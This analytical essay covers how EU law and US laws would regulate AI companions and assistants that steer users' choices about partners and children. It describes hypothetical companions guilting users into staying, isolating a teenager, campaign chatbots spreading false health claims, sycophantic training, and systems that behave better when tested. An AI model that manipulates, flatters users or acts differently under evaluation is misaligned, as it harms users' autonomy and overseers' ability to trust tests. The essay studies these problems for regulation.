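Turning off the companion's affection could also be painful. Goutbeek describes how users reacted as if they had lost a partner when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, and the company reversed the change. Here the subscriber would make the change himself, but he might still find the companion unbearable without its affection and turn it back on within days.

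A good switch would therefore remove only the guilt, letting him keep an evening chat and still go on dates. A switch that removed all warmth would be little better than cancelling. Because Article 17 would let users turn features off separately, regulators might be able to require a guilt-only switch, but they would first have to treat guilt as a separate feature.

According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. The company therefore could not have the companion plead with him to leave the switch alone.

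Other steering would continue with the switch off. The companion could still tell him in a neutral tone that most dates are a waste of time, or recommend a clinic that pays for recommendations. A switch meant for features that keep people using an app would also do little to help someone whose companion is rushing him into marriage.

### Opt-out or protection by default

Some members of the European Parliament want addictive features to stay off until the user turns them on. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat quoted in The Brussels Times, says that an opt-out hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on users, even though the apps' design undermines their choice. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, calls the opt-out a "historic mistake". Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, defends it as proportionate, saying that many consumers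 want these features and adults should have a choice.

The Commission considered but rejected turning the features off by default for everyone, partly because this might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, finds this hard to accept. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This figure is limited evidence because it excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer such consultations usually already care about the subject.

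Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, also fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. The warning is reasonable, but companies could make the permission requests for an opt-in just as tiresome.

A more serious concern is that companies could use the switch as a defence. If the companion in case 1 manipulated the subscriber, the company might say that he could have turned the feature off. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that a switch does not excuse a practice that Article 10 or the general rules on unfairness would forbid.

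The default probably matters less for dedicated companions than the dispute suggests. Someone who downloads a companion wants a relationship and would turn the setting on within the first minute, before they could know how attached they would become. The default matters more for general assistants, because many people who come to rely on AI as a friend or partner began by using it for work, as Goutbeek notes. With an opt-in, someone who wanted help with emails would have to choose to have the assistant act as if it were fond of them.

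### Testing the KIDS Act on a 16-year-old

Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act would protect minors by default. It would limit simulated relationships that are likely to create dependency, and it would limit the reuse of earlier conversations except for safety. According to Roeingh, providers would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though small companies would be exempt from monitoring. A companion built into a social network or game could not start automatically or appear prominently.

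Suppose a 16-year-old girl tells her AI companion that she likes a boy in her class, and it replies that boys will always disappoint her but it never will. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would let her open her own social media account, since it sets the age limit at 15, but Article 14 would still protect her as a minor.

The reply simulates a relationship, because the companion offers itself as a better partner than the boy. It also discourages her from seeing him, and Roeingh treats pulling a child away from other people as a sign that use is turning into reliance. One reply is unlikely to make her dependent, so an assessor would need to check whether the companion regularly responds this way, for instance by creating fifty test accounts for 16-year-olds and mentioning a boy in each. The assessor would not need to show that she stopped talking to him.

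Small changes to the example could change the result.

| What happens | Would Article 14 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| The companion tells her, whenever she mentions a boy, that only it will never hurt her | Probably, because the simulated relationship is likely to make her dependent |
| The companion brings up what she said last month about her parents' divorce and tells her that love never lasts | Probably, because it reuses an earlier conversation and safety does not require it |
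| A homework assistant tells her, when she asks, that most teenage relationships end | Probably not, because it does not simulate a relationship |
| The companion urges her to move in with her boyfriend | Probably not, unless it uses a simulated relationship that is likely to make her dependent |
| The companion remembers that the boy hit her and warns her about meeting him | Probably not, because the exception for safety should apply |

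Article 14 is therefore better at stopping an AI companion from keeping her away from boys than at stopping it from hurrying her into living with a boy, because its purpose is to prevent dependence on AI systems rather than to protect decisions about partners.

The limit on memory also has gaps. In one long conversation, a girl may reveal everything a companion needs to influence her. Roeingh describes the limit as applying "by default", which may let her switch memory on. A companion she is fond of could give her a strong reason to.

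Training may be another gap, since Roeingh observes that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce constant empathy and agreement. This is probably less of a problem than it seems, because the duty covers "system behaviors" as well as design features. A provider could not easily excuse a possessive companion by saying that nobody had designed it to be possessive.

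Some critics oppose special rules for young users altogether. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that such rules stop young people from using chatbots for good reasons, require problematic age checks and often affect general chatbots too. It recommends better parental controls instead. The piece is about American bans, and the KIDS Act would not ban companions, but it would cover general chatbots and require age checks. Those checks would reduce privacy, since an adult who wants to talk to a chatbot about a miscarriage might first have to prove her age. But parental controls don't suit a 16-year-old who has good reasons not to discuss boys with her father.

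Article 14 would stop protecting the girl on her eighteenth birthday. The companion could then start remembering every conversation and acting as if it were jealous, and Article 17 of the DFA would give her only a switch. Adults might benefit indirectly if some providers decided that one safe design for everybody was cheaper than two versions, but nothing would oblige providers to use a single design.

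### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Adults already have a right to know that they are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people to tell them this no later than the first interaction, unless it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

The duty to disclose is very useful when a system pretends to be human. Suppose a dating app fills its listings with chatbots posing as women, and a subscriber spends three months writing to one of them instead of meeting anyone. A clear notice that the match is a chatbot would probably end that relationship at once.

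A notice that the companion is software would do little in case 1, because the subscriber already knows. The law may not require one anyway, since the company advertises the product as an AI companion. Knowing that it is software does not necessarily protect him. Goutbeek reports that some people feel guilty when they cannot give their companions enough attention, as if the companions had real needs.

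A notice at the first interaction also comes long before most of the steering. A user may read it in January, when the companion is new, and cancel a date in August because the companion sounds hurt. In case 5, a notice would not reveal that the assistant's answers favor one choice about parenthood.

Telling users what the system is optimized to achieve would help more. An app could explain that its companion sounds sad when people leave because sad messages keep them chatting. Some evidence supports this approach. De Freitas has found that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting when they perceive manipulative intent. The finding may not extend to guilt, and few companies would volunteer such an explanation.

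The AI Act requires a separate notice if a system infers emotions from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. A companion would need this notice to detect sadness in a subscriber's voice but not in his typed messages, although it could use the information in the same way.

### Advertising limits, a duty of care and safety ratings

Goutbeek wants the law to address the incentives behind harmful companion design as well as the design itself. The paper proposes three measures for the DFA. It appeared in April 2026, before the Commission published the DFA.

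The first would restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. Goutbeek argues that with a subscription, each message uses the provider's computing power, so the ideal customer gets a lot of value from little use. A provider that relies on advertising earns more when people stay longer and reveal more about themselves.

Advertising often pays for free access, so a restriction could leave people who can't afford a subscription without a chatbot. Goutbeek replies that chatbots with real medical benefits should go through medical approval, and that losing free access to support that doesn't work is no special injustice. But a chatbot that isn't a medical treatment may still comfort a lonely person for an evening, and losing that comfort would matter to her.

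The restriction also wouldn't solve case 1. The company in that case earns its money from subscriptions, which may give it a reason to limit how many messages people send, but it still has a reason to keep the subscriber away from a girlfriend who might make him cancel.

Goutbeek also suggests a narrower ban on paid influence inside AI-generated answers. This would prohibit the clinic in case 2 from paying for a recommendation, even if the assistant disclosed the payment. As of April 2026, no major provider was placing sponsored content in its chatbot's answers, so a ban would have met little commercial resistance. It would have a small drawback, because some users might welcome a clearly labelled offer from a clinic.

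The second measure is a duty of care, which would apply based on how people use a system rather than how its provider markets it. Providers would have to involve clinical experts, monitor outcomes and direct people to professional help when appropriate. They could not use guilt to stop people from leaving, or present a chatbot as in love with its user. They would also have to let users take their data to another service and plan for what happens when a companion closes down.

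The ban on using guilt is the most convincing part because it describes specific conduct, and a regulator could enforce it in case 1 without deciding whether the subscriber would be happier with a girlfriend. The ban on simulated love is harder to justify for adults, many of whom choose companions for that purpose, know the love isn't real, and may not be harmed by it.

Like consumer law, a general duty of care would be hard to apply to relationship advice because there are no agreed standards for it, and a cautious provider might refuse to give such advice at all. Monitoring outcomes could also mean examining some of the most private conversations people have. Data portability would make it easier to leave a bad companion, but it could give the next company a complete record of what upsets the user.

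The third measure is an independent safety rating, modelled on the European New Car Assessment Programme, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997. The programme cannot give manufacturers orders, but its star ratings influence buyers. After the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Goutbeek cites research in which cars with five stars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than cars with two. A rating body for AI companions could test whether they try to make users feel guilty when they leave, and whether they do so only in some languages. Providers could not obstruct the tests.

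AI companions are harder to test than cars because they adapt to each user and may change with every update, while two cars of the same model behave almost identically in a crash. A companion's worst behaviour might appear only after months of use, and a system might behave better when it detects a test. Buyers may also respond differently to the results, because some people will prefer a companion that sends messages begging them to stay, whereas nobody wants a car that crumples.

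Ratings would still be worth trying, because testers could compare apps without proving that any of them broke the law. They should test for pressure both to avoid relationships and to stay in them. A tester could tell each companion about a promising date in one set of conversations and about doubts over a boyfriend in another, then count how often it discourages the date or pushes the user to stay with the boyfriend. If testers checked only for guilt when users say goodbye, an app could get a top rating while rushing its users into marriage.

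## Steering without a sale by governments, campaigners and general assistants

The ministry in case 3 and the campaign group in case 4 sell nothing to the people they influence, so the UCPD usually does not apply to them. The provider in case 5 is a trader, but a user who asks its assistant whether to become a parent is not making a transactional decision.

A public body that has something to sell can be a trader. In *BKK Mobil Oil* (2013), a German statutory health insurer had warned members on its website that they might lose money by switching to another insurer. The EU's Court of Justice held that the UCPD applied, even though the insurer was a public body with a public task. If a city charged for a matchmaking app, or a campaign group's chatbot sold a course on natural family planning, an assessor could probably treat either as a trader. The UCPD would still not cover free advice with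 nothing to buy.

Other laws do not depend on a sale.

| Law | Ministry's chatbot (case 3) | Campaign group's chatbot (case 4) | Assistant with a lean (case 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Applies | Applies | Applies, but a lean may not be a manipulative technique |
| GDPR | Applies to what users confide | Applies to what users confide | Applies to what users confide |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Binds the ministry directly | Protects the group's speech, within limits | Binds the provider only through national law |
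| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Bind the company behind the underlying model | Bind the company behind the underlying model | Bind the company behind the underlying model |

### Public bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to "both public and private actors", according to the European Commission's FAQ page *Scope and objectives*. The Act's definitions of provider and deployer expressly include public authorities. The ministry in case 3 had the chatbot developed, so it is the provider if it offers the chatbot under its own name. It is also the deployer because it runs the service, and hiring a contractor does not change that, according to paragraph 18 of the Commission's Guidelines.

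Article 5 bans putting a prohibited system into service or using one, even without commercial activity. The ban can therefore apply to a ministry whose chatbot gives free advice, although the ministry may not have placed the chatbot on the market if free advice is not a commercial activity. The same applies to the campaign group in case 4. Releasing its chatbot under an open-source licence would not exempt the group either, because the open-source exemption does not cover systems prohibited by Article 5 (paragraph 36).

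The AI Act's exclusion for national security is unlikely to cover a government chatbot that gives family advice, because it applies only to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Some governments might still try to rely on it, since politicians sometimes describe low birth rates as a threat to the nation's survival and fewer births eventually mean fewer soldiers. But the Court of Justice understands national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, and has held that it does not include road safety (paragraph 23). A couple's decision to stop at one child is hardly such an activity. Even if a court accepted the argument about soldiers, the chatbot would also have a civilian purpose, and the AI Act covers systems with both kinds of purpose (paragraph 25).

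Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, explains that for personal data the exclusion covers only processing by purely governmental authorities. A ministry that obtained its data from a company's pregnancy-tracking app would therefore still have to follow data protection law.

A better argument for the ministry is that the AI Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and family policy belongs to national governments. But in *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), a case about drivers' penalty points, the Court of Justice limited a similar exclusion in the GDPR to national security and comparable activities. The Act's prohibitions would therefore probably still apply to a government that used AI to raise or lower the birth rate.

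A public body may face a much weaker penalty than a company would. Each EU country decides whether and how far its authorities can fine public bodies (paragraph 55), so in some countries a ministry might have to withdraw its chatbot without paying a fine.

### Official matchmaking in Japan and elsewhere

No government appears to run a chatbot like the one in case 3, but Japanese authorities have used AI for years to introduce single people to each other. The Jakarta Post's *Japan government secures funding for AI to help singles find love* (2021) reported that 19 of the country's 47 prefectures had such systems. The central government was offering to pay two thirds of the cost if several local services pooled their users. By March 2023, 31 prefectures had such systems, according to ABS-CBN's *Japan tries to boost marriage rate through AI*. The system in Ehime, in western Japan, uses members'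 registered personal information to recommend partners.

Tokyo launched an app, TOKYO Enmusubi, in September 2024. SoraNews24's *Tokyo government's official AI-powered dating app Tokyo Enmusubi has officially launched* (2024) describes the survey behind it, in which 67% of 3,267 residents hoped to marry one day, but about 69% of those had not started looking for a partner. Applicants pay a fee, attend an online interview, and prove their income and that they are single. According to Bernama's *Tokyo Gov't Launches AI Dating App To Match Couples, Boost Births* (2024), the AI then matches them on their values.

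The Tokyo app's results so far are modest. The Straits Times' *Tokyo government dating app achieves 265 marriages* reports that about 36,000 people had applied by the end of June 2026, that 16,000 were registered members, and that 265 couples had married. These marriages cannot explain much of Tokyo's recent demographic change, although Sim (2026) gives the app some of the credit in *Tokyo reverses baby bust with AI matchmaking and generous subsidies*. The city registered 3,040 more marriages in 2025 than in 2024, which is more than eleven times the app's total since it opened. Some of the 265 couples would presumably have found other partners without it.

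An app like this would probably be lawful under Article 5, because it openly serves people who want to marry. The city is open about its aim. A flyer by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2026) advertises singles' evenings with a tour of a wedding venue, as part of a campaign to strengthen the push towards marriage. People who do not want to marry do not have to attend. Tokyo's governor, Yuriko Koike, told Sim that marrying and having children is "entirely a matter of individual choice".

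The matching itself would be easier to abuse. If an official app quietly ranked people who did not want children at the bottom of everybody's list, a member who also did not want them might conclude that nobody else felt the same way. There is no sign that Tokyo does this, but members could not easily tell if it did.

Governments can also steer people through privately run apps. International Business Times UK reports that Kochi Prefecture pays residents aged 20 to 39 up to 20,000 yen a year towards the cost of approved dating apps. The subsidy supports the use of algorithms whose owners may earn more if users stay single and keep paying.

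Elsewhere, the use of AI is less clear. In 2023, the Chinese press reported that an official app in the city of Guixi used data on single residents to suggest matches. South Korean cities such as Seongnam have organised large blind-date events, but these do not depend on AI. All these programmes help people meet, which is different from persuading a hesitant couple to have a child.

### When a birth campaign becomes manipulation

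The AI Act contains no exception for government campaigns. The passage that explains the bans, *Recital 29* on the European Commission's website, protects lawful medical treatment and "common and legitimate commercial practices" such as advertising. A ministry's family advice is normally neither. *Recital 28*, on the same site, names "social control practices" among the misuses of AI that the bans address, which suggests that lawmakers had governments in mind as well as companies.

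A ministry doesn't need an exception to run an honest campaign, because anyone may use lawful persuasion. It could use a chatbot to tell people on the first screen that the government would like them to have more children, give accurate information about fertility and parental leave, and help couples apply for a nursery place. This would be lawful even if more of them had a child as a result.

The chatbot in case 3 differs because its users come for family advice and may not know that the contractor chooses its conversational style to increase births. If frightening users leads to more births than informing them, the contractor keeps the style that frightens them, which can be manipulative even if nobody planned it.

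The European Commission says in paragraph 59 that the bans aim to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". A hidden birth target comes very close to doing this, because the contractor records a failure even if a woman thinks carefully, uses everything the chatbot has told her and decides against a child.

The table applies the same standards to governments that want more births and those that want fewer. Article 5 prohibits a manipulative or deceptive technique only if its other conditions, including significant harm, are also met.

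| To raise births | To lower births | Likely view of the technique |
|---|---|---|
| States its aim and lists childcare benefits | States its aim and lists free contraception | Lawful persuasion |
| Gives accurate figures on fertility and age | Gives accurate figures on the cost of a third child | Lawful persuasion |
| Brings up a user's lonely father whenever she hesitates | Brings up her sister's traumatic birth whenever she hesitates | Manipulative |
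| Says falsely that parental benefits end next year | Says falsely that a third child will cost her all her benefits | Deceptive |

The ministry's chatbot differs from the European Commission's stop-smoking example, to which the ministry could compare it. In that example, the health benefits outweigh the discomfort of quitting, and the same people experience both. If a chatbot frightens a woman into having a child, much of the benefit the ministry hopes for, such as a larger workforce in 2050, goes to other people.

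It might also argue that people have children because of their partners, wages and housing, not because of a chatbot. Recital 29 makes some allowance for outside factors that a provider could not reasonably have foreseen. However, the contractor can optimise the chatbot only by comparing what users do after different styles of conversation, and those comparisons are the evidence an assessor needs. Births take at least nine months to show up, so the contractor would probably track something faster, such as whether users say they have stopped using contraception. If many more users say this after frightening messages than after neutral ones, the frightening messages have probably changed their decisions.

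The assessor would then need evidence that significant harm was reasonably likely. For example, if a campaign led thousands of women to become pregnant, some would suffer medical complications. A ministry that used fear only to get couples to read a leaflet about nursery places might not meet this threshold.

### What human rights law adds

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the ministry whether or not it uses AI. In *Evans*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Article 8's protection of private life covers the decision whether to become a parent. Two other judgments concern pressure or misinformation from public hospitals.

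In *V.C. v Slovakia* (2011), hospital staff told a Roma woman that another pregnancy could be fatal, then had her sign a request for sterilisation while she was in labour. The court found a violation of Article 8, among others, because she had not given informed consent. In *P. and S. v Poland* (2012), a pregnant 14-year-old was entitled to an abortion, but hospital staff gave her and her mother misleading and contradictory information, and a doctor took the girl to a priest without asking whether she wanted to see one. The court again found a violation of Article 8.

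These judgments show that the Convention can protect people from official pressure in either direction. But both cases involved much more than advice, since one woman lost her fertility in an operation and the hospitals in the Polish case controlled access to a procedure. A court might decide that a free chatbot, which people can close at any time, does not interfere with private life. The comparison would be closer if users could get a contraception appointment only through the chatbot.

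If the court did find an interference, the ministry would have to show that the interference had a legal basis, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Article 8 lists the "economic well-being of the country" among the legitimate aims, so a government worried about pensions could probably meet the legitimate-aim requirement. It would struggle to show that hidden emotional pressure was necessary, since it could spend the money on childcare instead.

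*Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v Denmark* (1976) offers a useful standard for what governments may say. Danish parents objected to compulsory sex education in state schools. The court allowed the lessons, but held that the state must convey information in an objective, critical and pluralistic manner and must not indoctrinate pupils against their parents' convictions. The judgment concerned the right to education, and adults can stop using a chatbot more easily than children can leave a classroom. Even so, a chatbot that gives arguments on both sides would meet the standard much better than one whose contractor removes any argument found to lower births.

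The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects private and family life, but it binds national authorities only when they implement EU law. A ministry is probably implementing EU law at least when it processes users' personal data under the GDPR. It would normally need a woman's explicit consent, or a specific law that permits it, to use what she has confided about a miscarriage.

### False claims by campaigners

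The campaign group's two chatbots in case 4 falsely claim that the pill causes permanent infertility and that nearly every pregnancy after 35 ends in miscarriage. Fertility normally returns after women stop taking the pill, and about one in five pregnancies between the ages of 35 and 39 ends in miscarriage.

Both chatbots use deceptive techniques, because a deceptive effect is enough even if the campaigners sincerely believe what they say. The group could not call the claims accidental errors by the model if it told the model to make them. Significant harm is easier to show for the claim about the pill, since a user who stops taking it may be pregnant within weeks. The miscarriage claim may take years to do damage, and a 36-year-old who believes it could still change her mind. But among thousands of users, some are likely to lose their last chance of having a child because of it.

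Article 5(1)(a) therefore probably prohibits the first chatbot and may well prohibit the second. But a campaign group has a defence that the ministry lacks, because Article 10 of the Convention and Article 11 of the Charter protect its freedom of expression.

That freedom covers claims that most experts reject. In *Hertel v Switzerland* (1998), a trade association for electrical appliances had obtained a court order under unfair competition law against a Swiss researcher who published claims that microwaved food was dangerous to health. The European Court of Human Rights found that the order violated Article 10, although his view was a minority one and might have had no merit. In *Salov v Ukraine* (2005), the applicant had distributed a forged newspaper report that a presidential candidate was dead. The court went further and held that Article 10 does not forbid people to pass on information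 even if they strongly suspect that it may be untrue.

In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v Ireland* (1992), the court also protected people who want information about reproduction. Irish courts had banned two counselling organisations from telling pregnant women about abortion clinics in Britain. The court found that the ban violated Article 10, partly because it was absolute, whatever a woman's age, health or reasons. The case shows that a power to control what campaigners say about pregnancy can keep women from facts they need, though the information was accurate, so the judgment does not protect lies.

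One good reason to leave campaigners out of a ban is that official medical advice sometimes changes, and someone has to be allowed to challenge it. A government that runs its own birth campaign, as in case 3, would also have an interest in treating opposing campaigners as deceptive. Under a broad ban, a group that wanted to warn of a real but disputed side effect might stay silent rather than risk a fine of millions.

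The opposing argument depends on how the chatbot delivers the claim. Hertel published his views where other scientists could answer them, whereas a chatbot can tell a woman in private that the pill will make her infertile and remind her that her sister needed IVF. It can do this with thousands of women at once, changing its arguments for each, so critics may not know what to rebut.

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that a powerful medium can justify stricter rules. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the court upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on all paid political advertising on television and radio, which had prevented an animal rights group from running a television advertisement. It relied partly on the immediate and powerful effect of broadcasting. The group could still use newspapers, posters and the internet. By the same reasoning,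 a rule against false health claims in personalised conversations might be proportionate if campaigners remained free to publish the same claims openly, though the narrow vote suggests that the rule would have to be drafted carefully.

France already has something similar. In 2017 it extended an existing offence of obstructing access to abortion to cover misleading online claims. The Constitutional Council allowed this but limited it to protect free expression. Publishing information for the general public is not enough for an offence. Somebody must try to obstruct one or more particular people. Where the offence consists of misleading them, they must also have asked for information, not an opinion, from somebody who has or claims to have expertise. A chatbot that presents itself as an expert and answers a woman's question falsely would fit these limits well. But the offence concerns only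 abortion, so it wouldn't cover false claims that frighten people out of having children.

The French limits would also work well for reproductive decisions more generally. Under them, a campaigner's chatbot could say that large families are happier, that having children is selfish, or that God wants people to marry. Regulators would act only if it answered a request for information with a demonstrably false factual claim about health. This would still allow some manipulation, such as emotional appeals that make no false claims, but campaigners need to be able to appeal to emotions.

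Other rules add little. The EU's regulation on political advertising bans profiling with sensitive data, such as health data, for online ads. It could apply if a political party ran the chatbot, but advice to stop taking the pill is not normally political advertising. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting may meet the "significant effect" test in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions without causing the significant harm needed for the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI to apply.

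The GDPR also has an exception that might help campaigners. Political, philosophical and religious non-profits may process sensitive data about their members, or people in regular contact with them, without explicit consent if the non-profits have safeguards and do not pass the data on. A group might claim that someone who chats with its bot every evening is in regular contact with it. A court should probably reject that claim, because the rule was meant for things like membership lists.

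### A lean that no single conversation reveals

The assistant in case 5 leans one way on parenthood, although any single answer may be sensible and polite. A lean can come from training data if, for example, people who regret having children write about it online more often than contented parents do. It can also come from the people who rate a model's answers during training, if most of them share a view of a good life.

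Training on users' approval may have a different effect, because it rewards agreement. An assistant trained this way might encourage a user who sounds keen on having children and discourage one who sounds doubtful. It would favour neither choice on average, but it could push both users further in the direction they were already leaning than they would have gone without it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable, and said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The company's routine tests had missed the problem.

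A tester could distinguish a lean from flattery by writing matched pairs of questions. In one pair, both users are 31 and have stable jobs, but one is inclined to have a child and the other is inclined not to. If the assistant raises doubts with both kinds of user about equally often, it has no obvious lean. If it raises doubts with 60% of the keen users and 30% of the reluctant ones, it leans against having children. If it agrees with nearly everyone, the problem is flattery.

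Detecting a small lean takes many answers. Suppose a tester counts how often the assistant favours having a child when it takes a side. To distinguish a true rate of 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence, the tester needs about 4,900 answers, which a laboratory can easily collect but an ordinary user can't. The test also assumes that 50% is neutral, which is debatable. A neutral adviser who talked to 4,900 real people might well encourage more or fewer than half of them to have a child, depending on their circumstances.

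### Would the duties for general-purpose models reach it?

Article 5(1)(a) is unlikely to apply to the lean, but the AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which assistants and companions are built on. The strictest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the leading models easily exceed.

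Most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This description fits the ministry and the campaign group better than it fits the lean. If either built its chatbot on a leading model, the model's provider should already have considered whether people could use the model for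 personalised deception on a large scale.

A lean that nobody intended is hardly strategic and targets no one. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, having a significant impact on the EU market, and able to spread at scale. An assistant's lean spreads easily, since many products may use the same model. It is much less clearly specific to advanced models, because a small, cheap model trained on similar text could have the same lean. An assessor could answer that leans matter most in the best models because people rely on those most, but that argument is about a model's popularity, which is not quite the same as its capability.

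The impact might be significant even if each user barely notices it. Suppose 20 million people in the EU ask an assistant about having children in one year, and its slant changes the eventual decision of one in a thousand. Then 20,000 people would have a child, or not have one, because of the assistant. If each decision meant one birth more or fewer, the effect would equal about 0.6% of the EU's roughly 3.6 million annual births. Nobody would spot this in population statistics, because EU births have recently fallen by several percent from one year to the next. The number of users and the share influenced are invented, and no study has measured such an effect.

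The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A slight bias in life advice would probably not lead to any of these measures without good evidence that it changed decisions. The Commission has more urgent risks, and a provider could reasonably say that the Code does not mention advice about parenthood.

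The Commission would also be unwise to order a provider to correct the lean, because officials would then have to decide how enthusiastic an assistant should be about children. European governments have very different views on this, and some have birth targets. The Commission could instead encourage providers to run the matched-pair test on questions about partners and children and publish the results. Users could then choose an assistant knowing which way it leans, and researchers could check whether the lean grew from one version to the next.

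## How the United States, the United Kingdom and China treat the same conduct

None of the three countries has a ban worded like Article 5 of the AI Act. An American or British assessor would start with consumer law, which, like the UCPD, mostly protects decisions about products. China has gone further and, since 15 July 2026, has prohibited AI companions from damaging users' real relationships, whether the users are adults or children. But the regulator behind this rule also orders platforms to remove posts that discourage people from marrying.

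### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choice or conduct regarding a product. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

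In case 2, hiding the payment for recommending egg freezing is probably deceptive. The FTC expects endorsers to disclose payments their audience would not expect, and most people who ask an assistant about having children later would not expect one.

The FTC has also acted against lies about possible partners. In 2016, the operators of the dating site Ashley Madison agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle claims by the FTC and several states, partly over fake profiles of women that lured men into paying. The injury was the money the men spent and didn't include the time they could have spent meeting real women.

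In case 1, the companion's hurt-sounding replies are harder to challenge. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A subscriber who has missed six months of dates but is healthy and solvent would struggle to show substantial injury, and the company would also argue that he could have closed the app. The FTC has no general power over non-profit organisations, so it probably could not act against the campaign group in case 4.

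In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It used its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

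On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a broader investigation of AI companies, which had reportedly been under way for months. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. The FTC has demanded documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Neither report suggests that the agency is looking at advice about partners or children.

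State attorneys general enforce their own consumer laws, and eight of them have sued OpenAI, according to Engadget. A coalition of 40 has also intervened in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's owner. The coalition wants any sale of the business to address the privacy of users' conversations, which include emotional and health-related disclosures, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026). Without such protection, a buyer might acquire a detailed record of what a user told a character about her miscarriage.

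### Companion laws in California and New York

California's SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for handling users' suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

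New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users of any age, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law regulates advice about partners or children. New York's definition mentions romantic relationships, but only to identify which products the law covers. The company in case 1 could remind its subscriber every three hours that his companion is software, have the companion sound hurt about his date between reminders, and still comply with both laws. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can lead people to use an app compulsively, but California's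 legislature removed that provision.

Laws in Oregon and Washington will come slightly closer when they take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Just Security, they will restrict some manipulative tactics aimed at minors, including messages that simulate abandonment. A companion that told a 16-year-old it would be all alone if she went out with a boy might break such a rule, but the restrictions would not cover the same message to an adult.

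General assistants also pose a difficulty, because people may use them as companions although nobody sells them as such. In *AI Companions for Mental Health*, Gennari and Palmieri (2026) criticise American and EU law for relying on a manufacturer's stated purpose when deciding whether a product is a medical device. They would look instead at what the system does. California's definition partly avoids this problem because it depends on what a chatbot can do. New York's depends on what the system is designed to do, so a provider could more easily argue that its assistant is outside the law.

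### What the pregnancy-centre rulings allow

An American law regulating a chatbot's advice would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents concern pregnancy centres that offer tests and counselling and try to persuade women not to have abortions. Like the campaign group in case 4, these centres influence reproductive decisions and usually charge nothing.

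In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres display a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court held, by five votes to four, that both requirements were probably unconstitutional. It reasoned that the first forced centres to advertise something they opposed, and that the second imposed a heavy burden to address a problem California had not shown to be more than hypothetical. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

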